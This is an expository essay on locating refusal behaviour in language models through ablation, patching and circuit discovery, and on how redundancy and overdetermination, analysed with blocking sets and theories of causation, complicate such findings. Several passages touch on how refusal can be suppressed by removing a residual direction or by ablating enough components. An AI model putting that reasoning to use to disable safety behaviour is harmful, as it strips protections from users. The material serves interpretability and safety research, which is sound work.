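# Multiple realizability and overdetermination as problems for locating safety behaviour in neural networks

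## How researchers locate a behaviour inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains the outputs of trained neural networks by finding the internal parts that cause them. Researchers in the field typically claim that a certain group of components inside a language model is the mechanism behind a certain behaviour. Someone who knows which components produce a safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, can monitor those components, strengthen them, or estimate how easily an attacker could disable them.

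Two ideas from philosophy bear on whether such claims are true. An effect is overdetermined when two or more causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. A function is multiply realizable when structures of different kinds can carry it out. If a model has two routes to a refusal, an experiment that finds one has not found the only mechanism, and disabling one may have no visible effect. How serious this is depends on what the experiments do, which depends on the architecture of language models.

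### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but it carries the outputs of earlier layers to later ones.

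A layer has two parts, and attention comes first. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a small "value" vector from the stream at each token, takes a weighted average of these over the current and earlier tokens, and adds the result, multiplied by a matrix of its own, to the stream at the current token. The weights depend on the content of the text, so a head can pick out one particular earlier word. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up. Next comes the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which handles each token position separately. It consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the stream x:

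x′ = x + Σ aₕ

x″ = x′ + Σ nⱼwⱼ

Here aₕ is the output of head h, nⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and wⱼ is the vector that neuron j writes. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can experiment on a single component by removing its output from the sum and leaving the others alone. This design also allows redundancy, because two attention heads can write the same information to the stream. Whatever a component writes stays there until a later component cancels it, and every later component can read it.

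A component here is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately: a neuron, a head, a whole MLP layer, an edge (a connection that carries one part's output to another), or a direction in the space of activations. Choosing among them involves trade-offs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of such units, notes that neurons are fine-grained and easy to go through one by one, but that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Heads are far fewer and can capture relations between tokens. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that no division of a network is uniquely correct and that the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. The choice matters for redundancy because two heads that duplicate each other are separate components at one level of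 description but parts of a single component, the attention layer, at the next level up.

### Ablation

Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution while the network runs and seeing what happens to the behaviour. The several methods of ablation differ in what they remove.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is simple but crude, because later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant, and its absence can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran into noisy results of this sort when they studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John, names John again as the giver of a drink, and breaks off just before the recipient. (The right answer is "Mary".)

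Researchers turned to mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps information that is constant across the set and removes information that varies. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserved the grammatical information but removed the information about which name occurred twice. The reference set must therefore vary in whatever the researchers want to remove. In a study of refusal, averaging over harmful prompts alone would leave the signal "this request is harmful" largely in place.

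Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other input. Like mean ablation, this keeps the network closer to its usual activations than zero ablation does.

Researchers also choose how widely the change spreads. Ablating a whole head sends the altered output to every later component, while ablating one edge sends it only to the component at the far end. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices and compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same ones. It found that seemingly minor variations could change a result considerably, so a finding that ablating X changed nothing is always about one particular way of ablating X.

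### Patching in two directions

Patching overwrites a component's activation with the value it takes on a chosen other input, so resample ablation is one form of it. Its advantage depends on choosing the other input well. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word: a request to explain how to make a bomb from everyday items, and the same request with "model" in place of "bomb". A chat model refuses the first and answers the second. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the other with the chosen component's activation replaced by the stored value. The researcher then compares the output with that of an unpatched run.

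Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. The clean run is the one that shows the behaviour, which here is the run on the bomb prompt.

- Noising corrupts one part of the clean run. The model processes the bomb prompt, but the chosen component has its activation from the harmless prompt. If refusal weakens, the component was necessary to maintain it in that run.
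- Denoising restores one part of a corrupted run. The model processes the harmless prompt, but the chosen component has its activation from the bomb prompt. If the model now refuses, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which responds to the two words together. Noising either one breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, but denoising the head alone does not. The neuron's stored activation already includes the head's effect, so restoring a behaviour by denoising a late component is not evidence that earlier components are unimportant.

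Neither direction can detect anything the two prompts share. The bomb pair can reveal components that respond to the change of word, but not a component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if the model could not produce a coherent refusal without it.

### Circuits and three tests for them

Few behaviours depend on just one component, so researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out the behaviour.

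Automated methods treat the model as a graph of components and edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one as repeatedly deleting the edges whose removal least affects the output.

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for the result. F(M) is the full model's average score on the task (in their case, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one), and F(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit C is ablated.

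Faithfulness is how closely a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full model M, so the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 heads that scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is the extent to which a circuit includes every component that contributes to the behaviour. If the same components K are removed from the circuit C and the full model M, the two should still perform similarly, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C. Wang and colleagues show why this matters with a model that contains two identical, separate circuits, either of which gives the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but removing its components leaves that circuit empty while the full model still succeeds through the other. A large circuit has too many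 subsets to check them all, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads showed only small differences, but a search for the worst cases found differences of up to 3.09, most of the original score. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a test from later work that needs less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and see whether performance collapses.

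Minimality means that every component in the circuit contributes to the behaviour. For each component v, there should be some set K such that removing v after K has a large effect, measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. K is removed first because a component with a duplicate looks useless until the duplicate is gone. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many circuit studies claim only to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one.

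### The usual evidence about refusal

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Researchers often study refusal because it is easy to provoke and fairly easy to score. They can look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", use a second model to classify the reply, or compare the logits of refusing and complying words. The best-known result concerns a direction rather than a head or neuron. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) suppressed refusal in 13 chat models by removing one direction from the residual stream and induced it by adding that direction.

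Researchers usually build the case for a set of components in several steps, as Chu and colleagues do in six models. They begin with correlations, identifying "detection heads" as those whose attention shifts most towards the word "bomb" and "refusal heads" as those whose output lies along the average difference between refusals and helpful replies. They then ablate growing shares of the detection heads and compare the damage with that from ablating equally many random heads, since removing anything might do some harm. Ablating detection heads sharply reduced the refusal heads' contribution, while ablating random heads barely changed it.

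Chu and colleagues then patched the detection heads. In five of the six models, noising these heads removed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in refusal-head contribution between harmful and neutral prompts, and denoising them supplied 39.4% to 70.6% of it. Finally, they amplified the components they had found, and in Qwen2.5 the share of safe replies under an optimised attack rose from 30% to 70%.

This is good evidence that the detection heads contribute, but weaker evidence that they are *the* mechanism. The ablation and patching experiments measure the output of the refusal heads, not whether the model refuses. Even in the best case, noising left about two-thirds of the gap, so something else accounted for most of it. In the sixth model, LLaMA-3, noising removed only 0.7%, and Chu and colleagues suggest that the pathway there may be more diffuse or partly bypassed.

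Other studies emphasise different components. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured how much each layer's update raises the logits of refusing words over complying ones. In 18 instruction-tuned models, MLP layers contributed more than attention to the refusal signal specific to harmful prompts, with the largest contributions near the end of the network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, patched layers, then heads and MLPs, on 256 pairs of prompts and found that the important components varied with the training method. These accounts identify different components, but they use different measures and may be compatible. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) presents its head ablations only as finding the components that most affect one internal measurement, not as fully characterising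 the circuit.

### When removing a component changes nothing

If a researcher ablates component X and the model refuses exactly as before, X may be irrelevant to refusal, or it may contribute to refusal while something else can also produce it. The output is the same in both cases.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes an experiment that took one head's output from a prompt the model answered and patched it into a prompt the model refused, to see whether the refusal would flip to an answer. For needless refusals of harmless requests, the most effective heads flipped 3 cases out of 49. For refusals of harmful requests, the 15 heads tested produced no flips in 10 cases. The paper concludes that refusal is spread over many layers. That may well be right, but the numbers alone would look much the same if those heads had nothing to do with refusal. The flip count is also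 an all-or-nothing score, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn can hide a real contribution that is too small to cross the threshold by itself.

The ambiguity affects the whole approach, because most of these methods measure a component's effect by changing only that component. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that these methods will systematically miss causes that act at the same time and have similar effects.

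Three situations can make a behaviour such as refusal hard to locate. Two sets of components may be active together and each be sufficient for the refusal, so ablating either one leaves it intact. One set may produce the behaviour while another takes over only when the first is ablated, as certain backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Different sets may also produce the same behaviour on different inputs or in different models, so a circuit found in one setting is missing from another even though the behaviour is still there.

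## The logic of sufficient sets and blocking sets

Ablating one component tests only one of many possible sets of components. If researchers knew how a model behaves with each set intact, they could tell an irrelevant component from a duplicated one. Nobody can run all those experiments on a real model, but the full table of results for a network with four components is small enough to work out by hand.

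### Refusal as a yes/no function

Let G be the set of all components in a network. Fix a prompt, a method of ablation and a rule for scoring a reply as a refusal. For any set S of components, let f(S) = 1 if the network refuses when S is intact and everything else is ablated, and f(S) = 0 if it does not. Then:

- S is a sufficient set if f(S) = 1.
- T is a blocking set if f(G∖T) = 0, so that ablating T and nothing else stops the refusal.

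Either kind of set is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same property.

Suppose that a network has four components and refuses if (A and B) or (C and D) are intact. A and C might be heads that detect a harmful request, while B turns A's output into a refusal and D does the same for C. Of the 16 possible sets of intact components, 7 produce a refusal, and each of them contains at least one complete route. The minimal sets are:

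- minimal sufficient sets: {A,B}, {C,D}
- minimal blocking sets: {A,C}, {A,D}, {B,C}, {B,D}

Blocking the refusal requires ablating one component from each of the two routes. Ablating a single component changes nothing, so a researcher who ablated all four one at a time would see no sign that any of them contributes.

Real refusal scores vary by degree, so f depends on where researchers put the threshold. Suppose two heads each add 1 to a refusal score. If the threshold is 2, refusal requires both heads, and if it is 1, either head is enough. The same two heads, writing the same outputs to the residual stream, can therefore both be necessary under one threshold and redundant under another.

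### How each list determines the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of every set in the collection. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that the smallest set that hits every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit, and that the smallest set that hits every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set. Both results hold provided that adding components never breaks the behaviour, a condition called monotonicity.

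A similar result for individual sets comes from research on explaining a classifier's decision by features of its input. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) connected the sets of features that are enough to fix a decision with the sets whose change can alter it. The result builds on earlier work by Raymond Reiter. As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states it, each minimal set of one kind is a minimal hitting set for the minimal sets of the other kind. The same logic applies to a network's components.

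In the four-component network, a set that hits {A,C}, {A,D}, {B,C} and {B,D} but leaves out A must contain both C and D. If it leaves out C, it must contain both A and B. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {A,B} and {C,D}, which are the minimal sufficient sets. Going the other way, choosing one member from {A,B} and one from {C,D} gives the four minimal blocking sets. In logical notation these are two ways of writing the same formula:

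(A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D) = (A ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ D) ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ D)

To prove this, first suppose S hits every blocking set but is not sufficient. Then ablating everything outside S stops the behaviour, so G∖S is a blocking set that S does not hit, which is a contradiction. Now suppose S is sufficient but misses some blocking set T. Then S lies inside G∖T. By monotonicity G∖T is also sufficient, so T is not a blocking set, which is again a contradiction.

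Hadad and colleagues use the duality to search for small circuits. Their algorithm ablates each component alone, then every pair, and so on, and records the blocking sets, whose ablation breaks the behaviour. After each round it computes the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set found so far, and it stops if that set is sufficient. On the four-component network, the first round finds no blocking sets. The second tests six pairs and finds four blocking sets, and the smallest set that shares a component with all four is a complete route. In an experiment on a 31-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, they stopped after testing sets of three neurons. Even an unfinished search gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs a simpler search had already found a circuit of that size, which shows that no smaller one exists.

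### Redundancy and points of failure

Suppose a network has k disjoint sufficient sets, meaning that no two of them share a component. If k is at least 2, no single component is necessary, because ablating it leaves at least one of the sets untouched. Every blocking set has at least k members, because it must include a different component from each sufficient set. If a model has five disjoint sufficient sets for refusal, an attacker has to disable at least five components to disable refusal.

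A network can be redundant even if no two of its sufficient sets are disjoint. Suppose a network refuses exactly when at least two of its three components are intact. Its minimal sufficient sets are the three pairs, and any two of these pairs share a component. Yet no single component is necessary, and blocking the refusal takes two ablations. A researcher who finds only overlapping circuits has therefore not ruled out redundancy.

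Disjoint blocking sets indicate nearly the opposite of redundancy, because each one is a separate place at which the behaviour can fail. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a small example, again with input features, in which the only minimal sufficient set is {2,3} and the minimal blocking sets are {2} and {3}. A network with one head that detects harmful requests and another that turns the detection into a refusal would have the same structure. Disabling either head would block the refusal, and there is no disjoint sufficient set to provide an alternative route. In general, if a network has m disjoint blocking sets, every sufficient set must contain at least m components.

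Sufficient sets and blocking sets are easy to confuse in an experiment. The four-component network can refuse through either {A,B} or {C,D}, so {A,C} and {B,D} are disjoint blocking sets. A researcher who ablates {A,C}, restores it and then ablates {B,D} will see refusal disappear both times, and might naturally but wrongly report {A,C} and {B,D} as two independent refusal mechanisms. Each ablation removed half of both routes. The results would have been the same in a network that needs all four components and has no redundancy. Evidence for redundancy has to come from ablations that leave refusal intact. In this network, refusal persists when only {A,B} is left and also when only {C,D} is left.

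A test that needs less computation is to find one circuit, remove it, and search the rest of the network for another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things. For each of four models, the researchers took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of at least 0.85, deleted its edges, and reran the same gradient-based search on what remained. The faithfulness of the circuits found in the second search stayed near zero in all four models. On the four-component network, the same procedure would find {A,B}, remove it, and then find {C,D}.

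If removing a circuit stops the behaviour, the circuit is a blocking set, and by the duality every other sufficient set must share a component with it. The animacy result is therefore evidence against a completely separate second circuit. It does not exclude alternatives that share some edges with the first circuit, as the pairs do in the two-out-of-three network. A second search can also fail because the method misses redundant components.

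### Monotonicity and the XOR example

Monotonicity sounds like a safe assumption, but Hadad and colleagues give a small network that violates it. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components that compute the following:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Since v₂ cancels v₃, and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it gives x₂ on every input when every component outside the circuit is set to zero.

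The circuit {v₁} is faithful. Adding v₂ changes the output to x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1, so {v₁,v₂} is not faithful. Adding v₃ as well makes the circuit faithful again. Whether the circuit is faithful depends on whether each component's partner is present.

This breaks the duality. In the full network, ablating any one of v₁ to v₅ makes the output wrong. A set that hits all of these one-member blocking sets must contain all five components, while the smallest faithful circuit has just one. Someone who relied on ablating single components would conclude that all five are necessary, although v₁ alone produces the correct output, and so does {v₂,v₄}. The cancellation causes this error, whereas redundancy in a monotonic network hides components that contribute.

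(Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set more strictly, as one whose removal leaves no faithful circuit anywhere in the remainder. They prove that under monotonicity this is equivalent to breaking the full model, which is the part a single ablation can check.)

Components can cancel each other out without XOR. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a network that sums the outputs of three nodes, where one performs the task, one always outputs +1, and one always outputs −1. Ablating only one constant node makes the sum wrong, but ablating both leaves it unchanged. The problem disappears if the researcher treats the two constant nodes as a single component, because they can then only be ablated together. Whether monotonicity holds can therefore depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. Language models also contain attention heads that lower the logit of the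 answer the model eventually gives, and adding one of these heads to a small circuit can break the circuit.

Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by making the test of faithfulness stricter. A circuit passes only if its output stays close to the full model's for every set of activations the other components could take over a range of inputs. They assume activations from different inputs in this range can be freely mixed. Adding a component to a circuit that passes then cannot make it fail, because the component's real activation is among the values already checked.

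Ordinary methods often fail to meet this standard. In four small image networks, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful across such a range of activations. The certified method reached 100% with circuits of similar size, but on the digit network it took about 12 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary methods took a fraction of a second. Such verification is not yet practical for large language models, but researchers can still look for violations by adding components back to a sufficient circuit a few at a time and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

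### Four grades of minimality

A circuit can be called minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, all of which require the circuit to be faithful.

| Grade | Further requirement | Example in the XOR network | Tests needed for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks it | {v₁,v₆} | About log n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁,v₂,v₃} | Up to about n² |
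| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂,v₄} | About n, if monotonic |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | No polynomial bound known |

(The paper's own example of a merely quasi-minimal circuit, {v₁,…,v₅}, is in fact locally minimal, since removing any one of the five breaks it.)

A locally minimal circuit can still contain many unnecessary components. For example, removing any one component from {v₁, v₂, v₃} might break the circuit, while removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves one that works. This cannot happen under monotonicity, because removing more components never repairs a broken circuit. Local minimality and subset-minimality are then equivalent.

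None of the four grades implies that a circuit is unique. In the four-component network, {A,B} and {C,D} both meet the highest grade. If the second route needed three components, {A,B} would be the only cardinally minimal circuit, but the second route could produce a refusal just as well. A proof that a circuit is the smallest possible is therefore no evidence that the model lacks another.

The usual automated search is greedy, removing components one at a time as long as the behaviour remains. If it goes through the four-component network in the order A, B, C, D, it removes A, because C and D still produce a refusal. It removes B for the same reason, then keeps C and D. In the reverse order it returns {A,B}. Both sets are faithful and as small as possible, and only the search order determines which one the researcher reports.

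### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe the same problem as one of logic gates. They classify the connections into a receiving component by how the senders combine:

- In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its senders are.
- In an OR gate, one active sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately and the contributions add up.

Noising reveals the senders of an AND gate, and denoising reveals those of an OR gate, as Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out. Noising switches one sender off, which stops an AND gate but not an OR gate, because the other sender keeps the OR gate running. Denoising switches one sender on, which activates an OR gate but not an AND gate, because the AND gate needs both senders. An ADDER gate responds in both cases. Later work has adopted the distinction, including *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which combines noising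 and denoising to recover all three gates.

Most circuit searches use noising and favour small circuits. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness keeps every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. A second OR edge would make the circuit larger without improving its faithfulness. The choice of edge is arbitrary. In a greedy search it depends on the order in which the search tests the edges, and in methods that learn a mask over the edges it depends on the mask's starting values. Methods that estimate effects from gradients can miss both edges, because they assess each one while the other is still active.

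Chen and colleagues also consider the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage. It contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge of each AND gate. In networks built from AND and OR gates, this circuit corresponds to a minimal blocking set, and the previous one to a minimal sufficient set. A search that optimises faithfulness alone finds only a sufficient set, and a high faithfulness score does not show whether the model has other sufficient sets.

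The researchers tested the classification on GPT-2 small, using the task of naming the recipient of a drink. They searched for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. They then removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how much the model's predictions changed, repeating this 30 times for each receiver.

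For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The theory predicts these results, but the OR result partly follows from how the researchers chose those edges, which were ones that noising had failed to detect. The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If one circuit is much larger than the other, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND or OR edges, so the researchers kept the two circuits about equal in size.

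Earlier work on these heads gives some independent support. The OR gates almost always joined heads previously assigned the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. An OR gate in GPT-2 small thus seems to be a set of interchangeable copies of one step.

If a noising search keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, repeated searches should return different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. They compared searches that used noising alone with searches that combined noising and denoising. For 1,000-edge circuits on the same task, pairs of noising circuits disagreed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits did. The average difference was about 90 edges when the method learned a mask, about 22 for a greedy search, and about 5 for a gradient-based method. For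 the mask method, the gap was 8% to 10% of the circuit's size at every size tested. The small gap for the gradient method also fits the theory, since a method that misses both edges of an OR gate does not arbitrarily keep one of them.

The discovered circuit can vary with the random seed, and also with the dataset used to find it, a problem that *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses. Disagreement between two circuits is therefore a reason to suspect redundancy, but not enough to establish it.

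Combining noising and denoising works best for a gate connected directly to the output, the case Chen and colleagues analyse. In the four-component network, two AND gates feed an OR gate, so testing one component at a time finds nothing in either direction. Switching off one component has no effect because the other AND gate still works, and switching one on has no effect because its partner is still off.

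Greedy searches do better but are still incomplete. When the components are tested in the order A, B, C, D, the noising search returns {C,D}. A denoising search switches A on and leaves it on because no refusal results. Switching on B then produces a refusal, so the search marks B as important and switches it off again. In the same way, it leaves C on and marks D, returning {B,D}, a minimal blocking set. Combining the two results still leaves out A. It would also classify C as an AND edge, B as an OR edge and D as an ADDER edge, although all four components play the same kind of role.

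### Why exhaustive search does not scale

Testing every combination of components is the sure way to find every sufficient set and every blocking set. A network with n components has 2ⁿ combinations, so the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would require about 2 × 10⁴³ experiments. Testing every pair of heads takes only 10,296 experiments, and testing every triple takes 487,344, so a thorough search for small blocking sets among heads is feasible. For larger sets, or for individual neurons, a thorough search soon becomes impossible.

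Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found strong limits on how much a better algorithm could reduce the number of these tests. They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a component. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input, so an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network exists only if P = NP. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also NP-complete. Requiring the circuit to work on all possible inputs makes the search harder still, and counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable. These problems are no easier in shallow networks, and none of the standard kinds of approximation that they considered makes them tractable.

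One of their problems, a direct test for overdetermination, is to determine whether the behaviour survives the ablation of every group of up to k components from a list H. For the four-component network, the answer is yes for k = 1 and no for k = 2. The problem is intractable in general but manageable when H is short. With 20 candidate heads, there are 1,350 groups of one to three, and researchers could test them all. The result would cover only those 20 heads, so researchers could still miss a backup outside the list.

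Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. The full network works and the empty circuit fails, so if a researcher removes components in a fixed order, the behaviour must stop at some point. A binary search finds such a point in about log n tests for n components. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular greedy searches often give useful results because they suit this easier problem, and that this also explains why the circuits they find can contain superfluous parts and vary between analyses. Hadad and colleagues show that a greedy search does better under monotonicity and returns a subset-minimal circuit. Finding one such circuit then takes little computation, but finding the smallest, or all of them, remains hard.

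These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have some regular structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

A complete table of f gives the outcome for every set of intact components, but it doesn't show which of those components produced the behaviour. Niels and Iván describe a network in which node A performs one part of a task and either B₁ or B₂ can perform the other. Normally B₁ inhibits B₂, which takes over only when B₁ is ablated. The minimal sufficient sets are {A,B₁} and {A,B₂}, and the minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B₁,B₂}. The table would be the same if B₁ and B₂ were both always fully active.

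## Symmetric overdetermination and what counts as a cause

The four-component network refuses if A and B are intact or if C and D are. Suppose that all four are active on a harmful prompt and that neither pair interferes with the other. The refusal is then symmetrically overdetermined, because each pair is sufficient to produce it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what counts as a cause in such cases. This matters for interpretability because most ablation experiments depend on one theory of causation.

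### The counterfactual test

That theory is the counterfactual analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973. As Mueller quotes it, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events actually happened, only the second condition is in doubt. Lawyers call this condition the "but-for" test, and a noising experiment applies it to a component.

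In the standard problem case, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered it. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so neither throw passes the test. Lewis also counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second, but no such chain leads from either throw to the shattering. The flight of Suzy's rock depends on her throw and its impact depends on its flight, but the shattering does not depend on its impact. Component A fails the test in the same way, because components C and D still produce a refusal without it.

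Describing the effect more finely might rescue the test, but it would also count too many things as causes. A bottle hit by two rocks breaks a little differently from a bottle hit by one, so perhaps *that* shattering would not have happened without Suzy. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* explains why Lewis and many others rejected this move, which they discussed for cases where one rock arrives first. A dog barking in the distance would make the glass vibrate imperceptibly and alter exactly how it breaks, so the bark would count as a cause too. The same problem arises for a network if we define the effect as the exact logits instead of the refusal. Nearly every component changes the logits slightly, so nearly every component would be a cause.

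*What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) argues that some cases of overdetermination would remain even under a complete description. Some philosophers hold instead that a complete description would turn every case into joint causation, in which each cause is necessary for the precise outcome. A neural network can illustrate the paper's claim. If a neuron's output cannot exceed 1, and either of two heads is enough to push it to that limit, the output is exactly 1 with one head or with both, so no finer description of that output would make both heads necessary.

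### Neither throw, the pair, or each

Taken at face value, the test implies that neither throw caused the shattering. This has some appeal when there are many contributors. No single vote changes the result of an 11–0 election, and Chockler and Halpern note in *Responsibility and Blame* that people do call the cause of such a victory "diffuse". But the test is little use to a researcher looking for the parts of a model that produce refusals, since it rules out all four components in a network where only they produce them.

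Another answer is that only the pair of throws is a cause. If neither throw had happened, the bottle would have survived, so the pair passes the test that each throw fails on its own. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, calls this view collectivism and defends its rival, individualism, on which each throw is a cause. One argument for individualism is that Suzy's rock strikes the bottle just as hard whether or not Billy throws, and it would be odd if his throw could stop hers from being a cause. A collectivist can reply that his throw changes whether hers makes a difference, which is what the test measures. Collectivists also need a rule to exclude irrelevant events, because the two throws plus a sneeze would also pass the test. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another, which would allow a further answer to the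 puzzle.

Individualists need a test that each throw can pass. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the effect (an INUS condition). Component A fits this definition. It cannot produce a refusal alone, but it is a necessary part of {A,B}, which is sufficient but unnecessary for a refusal because {C,D} is also sufficient.

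*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts how the legal scholar Richard Wright built on Mackie and on the lawyers Hart and Honoré to define a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) states this more formally. A is a cause of B if some set S of events that actually occurred includes A and is sufficient for B, while S without A is not sufficient. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because S can include her throw and leave out Billy's.

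In a monotonic network, the components that pass the NESS test are exactly the members of the minimal sufficient sets. If S is sufficient but S∖{A} is not, then every minimal sufficient subset of S contains A, because a sufficient subset without A would lie inside S∖{A} and, by monotonicity, make S∖{A} sufficient too. Researchers can run the test by ablating everything outside S, confirming that the model still refuses, and then ablating A as well to see whether the refusal stops.

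Halpern objects that the NESS test leaves "sufficient" undefined. Suppose someone drinks poisoned tea and dies. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient, but the person might have survived with immunity to the poison or a timely antidote. It is unclear whether the sufficient set should also include the absence of immunity and of an antidote, and where the list would end. For a network, the function f determines which sets are sufficient, but changing the prompt, ablation method or scoring rule can change those sets and therefore the causes.

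### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more formal approach. They describe a situation with variables and structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, as ablation does to a component. Their central idea, set out in *Causes and Explanations*, is that an effect may not depend on its cause in the actual situation but does depend on it under certain contingencies. For example, Suzy's throw would have made a difference if Billy had not thrown.

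Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares the original definition with a stricter one. In both, a set of events X is a cause of an outcome only if X and the outcome actually occurred, a counterfactual condition holds, and no smaller part of X would do. The definitions differ in the counterfactual condition:

- **Original.** There is some way of setting other variables, to any values, under which changing X stops the outcome. If those variables are set that way but X keeps its actual value, the outcome must still occur, even if any of the remaining variables are put back to their actual values.
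- **Modified.** There are some other variables (possibly none) such that, when they are held at their *actual* values, changing X stops the outcome.

Under the original definition each throw is a cause, since Suzy's throw makes the difference once Billy's is set to "no". The modified definition doesn't allow setting Billy's throw to "no", because he did throw. The bottle survives only if neither of them throws, so the pair of throws is the cause and each throw is "part of a cause". Halpern sees merit in both results. The original definition matches the way people usually call each throw a cause. The modified definition distinguishes this case from one where it takes both rocks to break the bottle, since in that case it counts each throw as a cause by itself.

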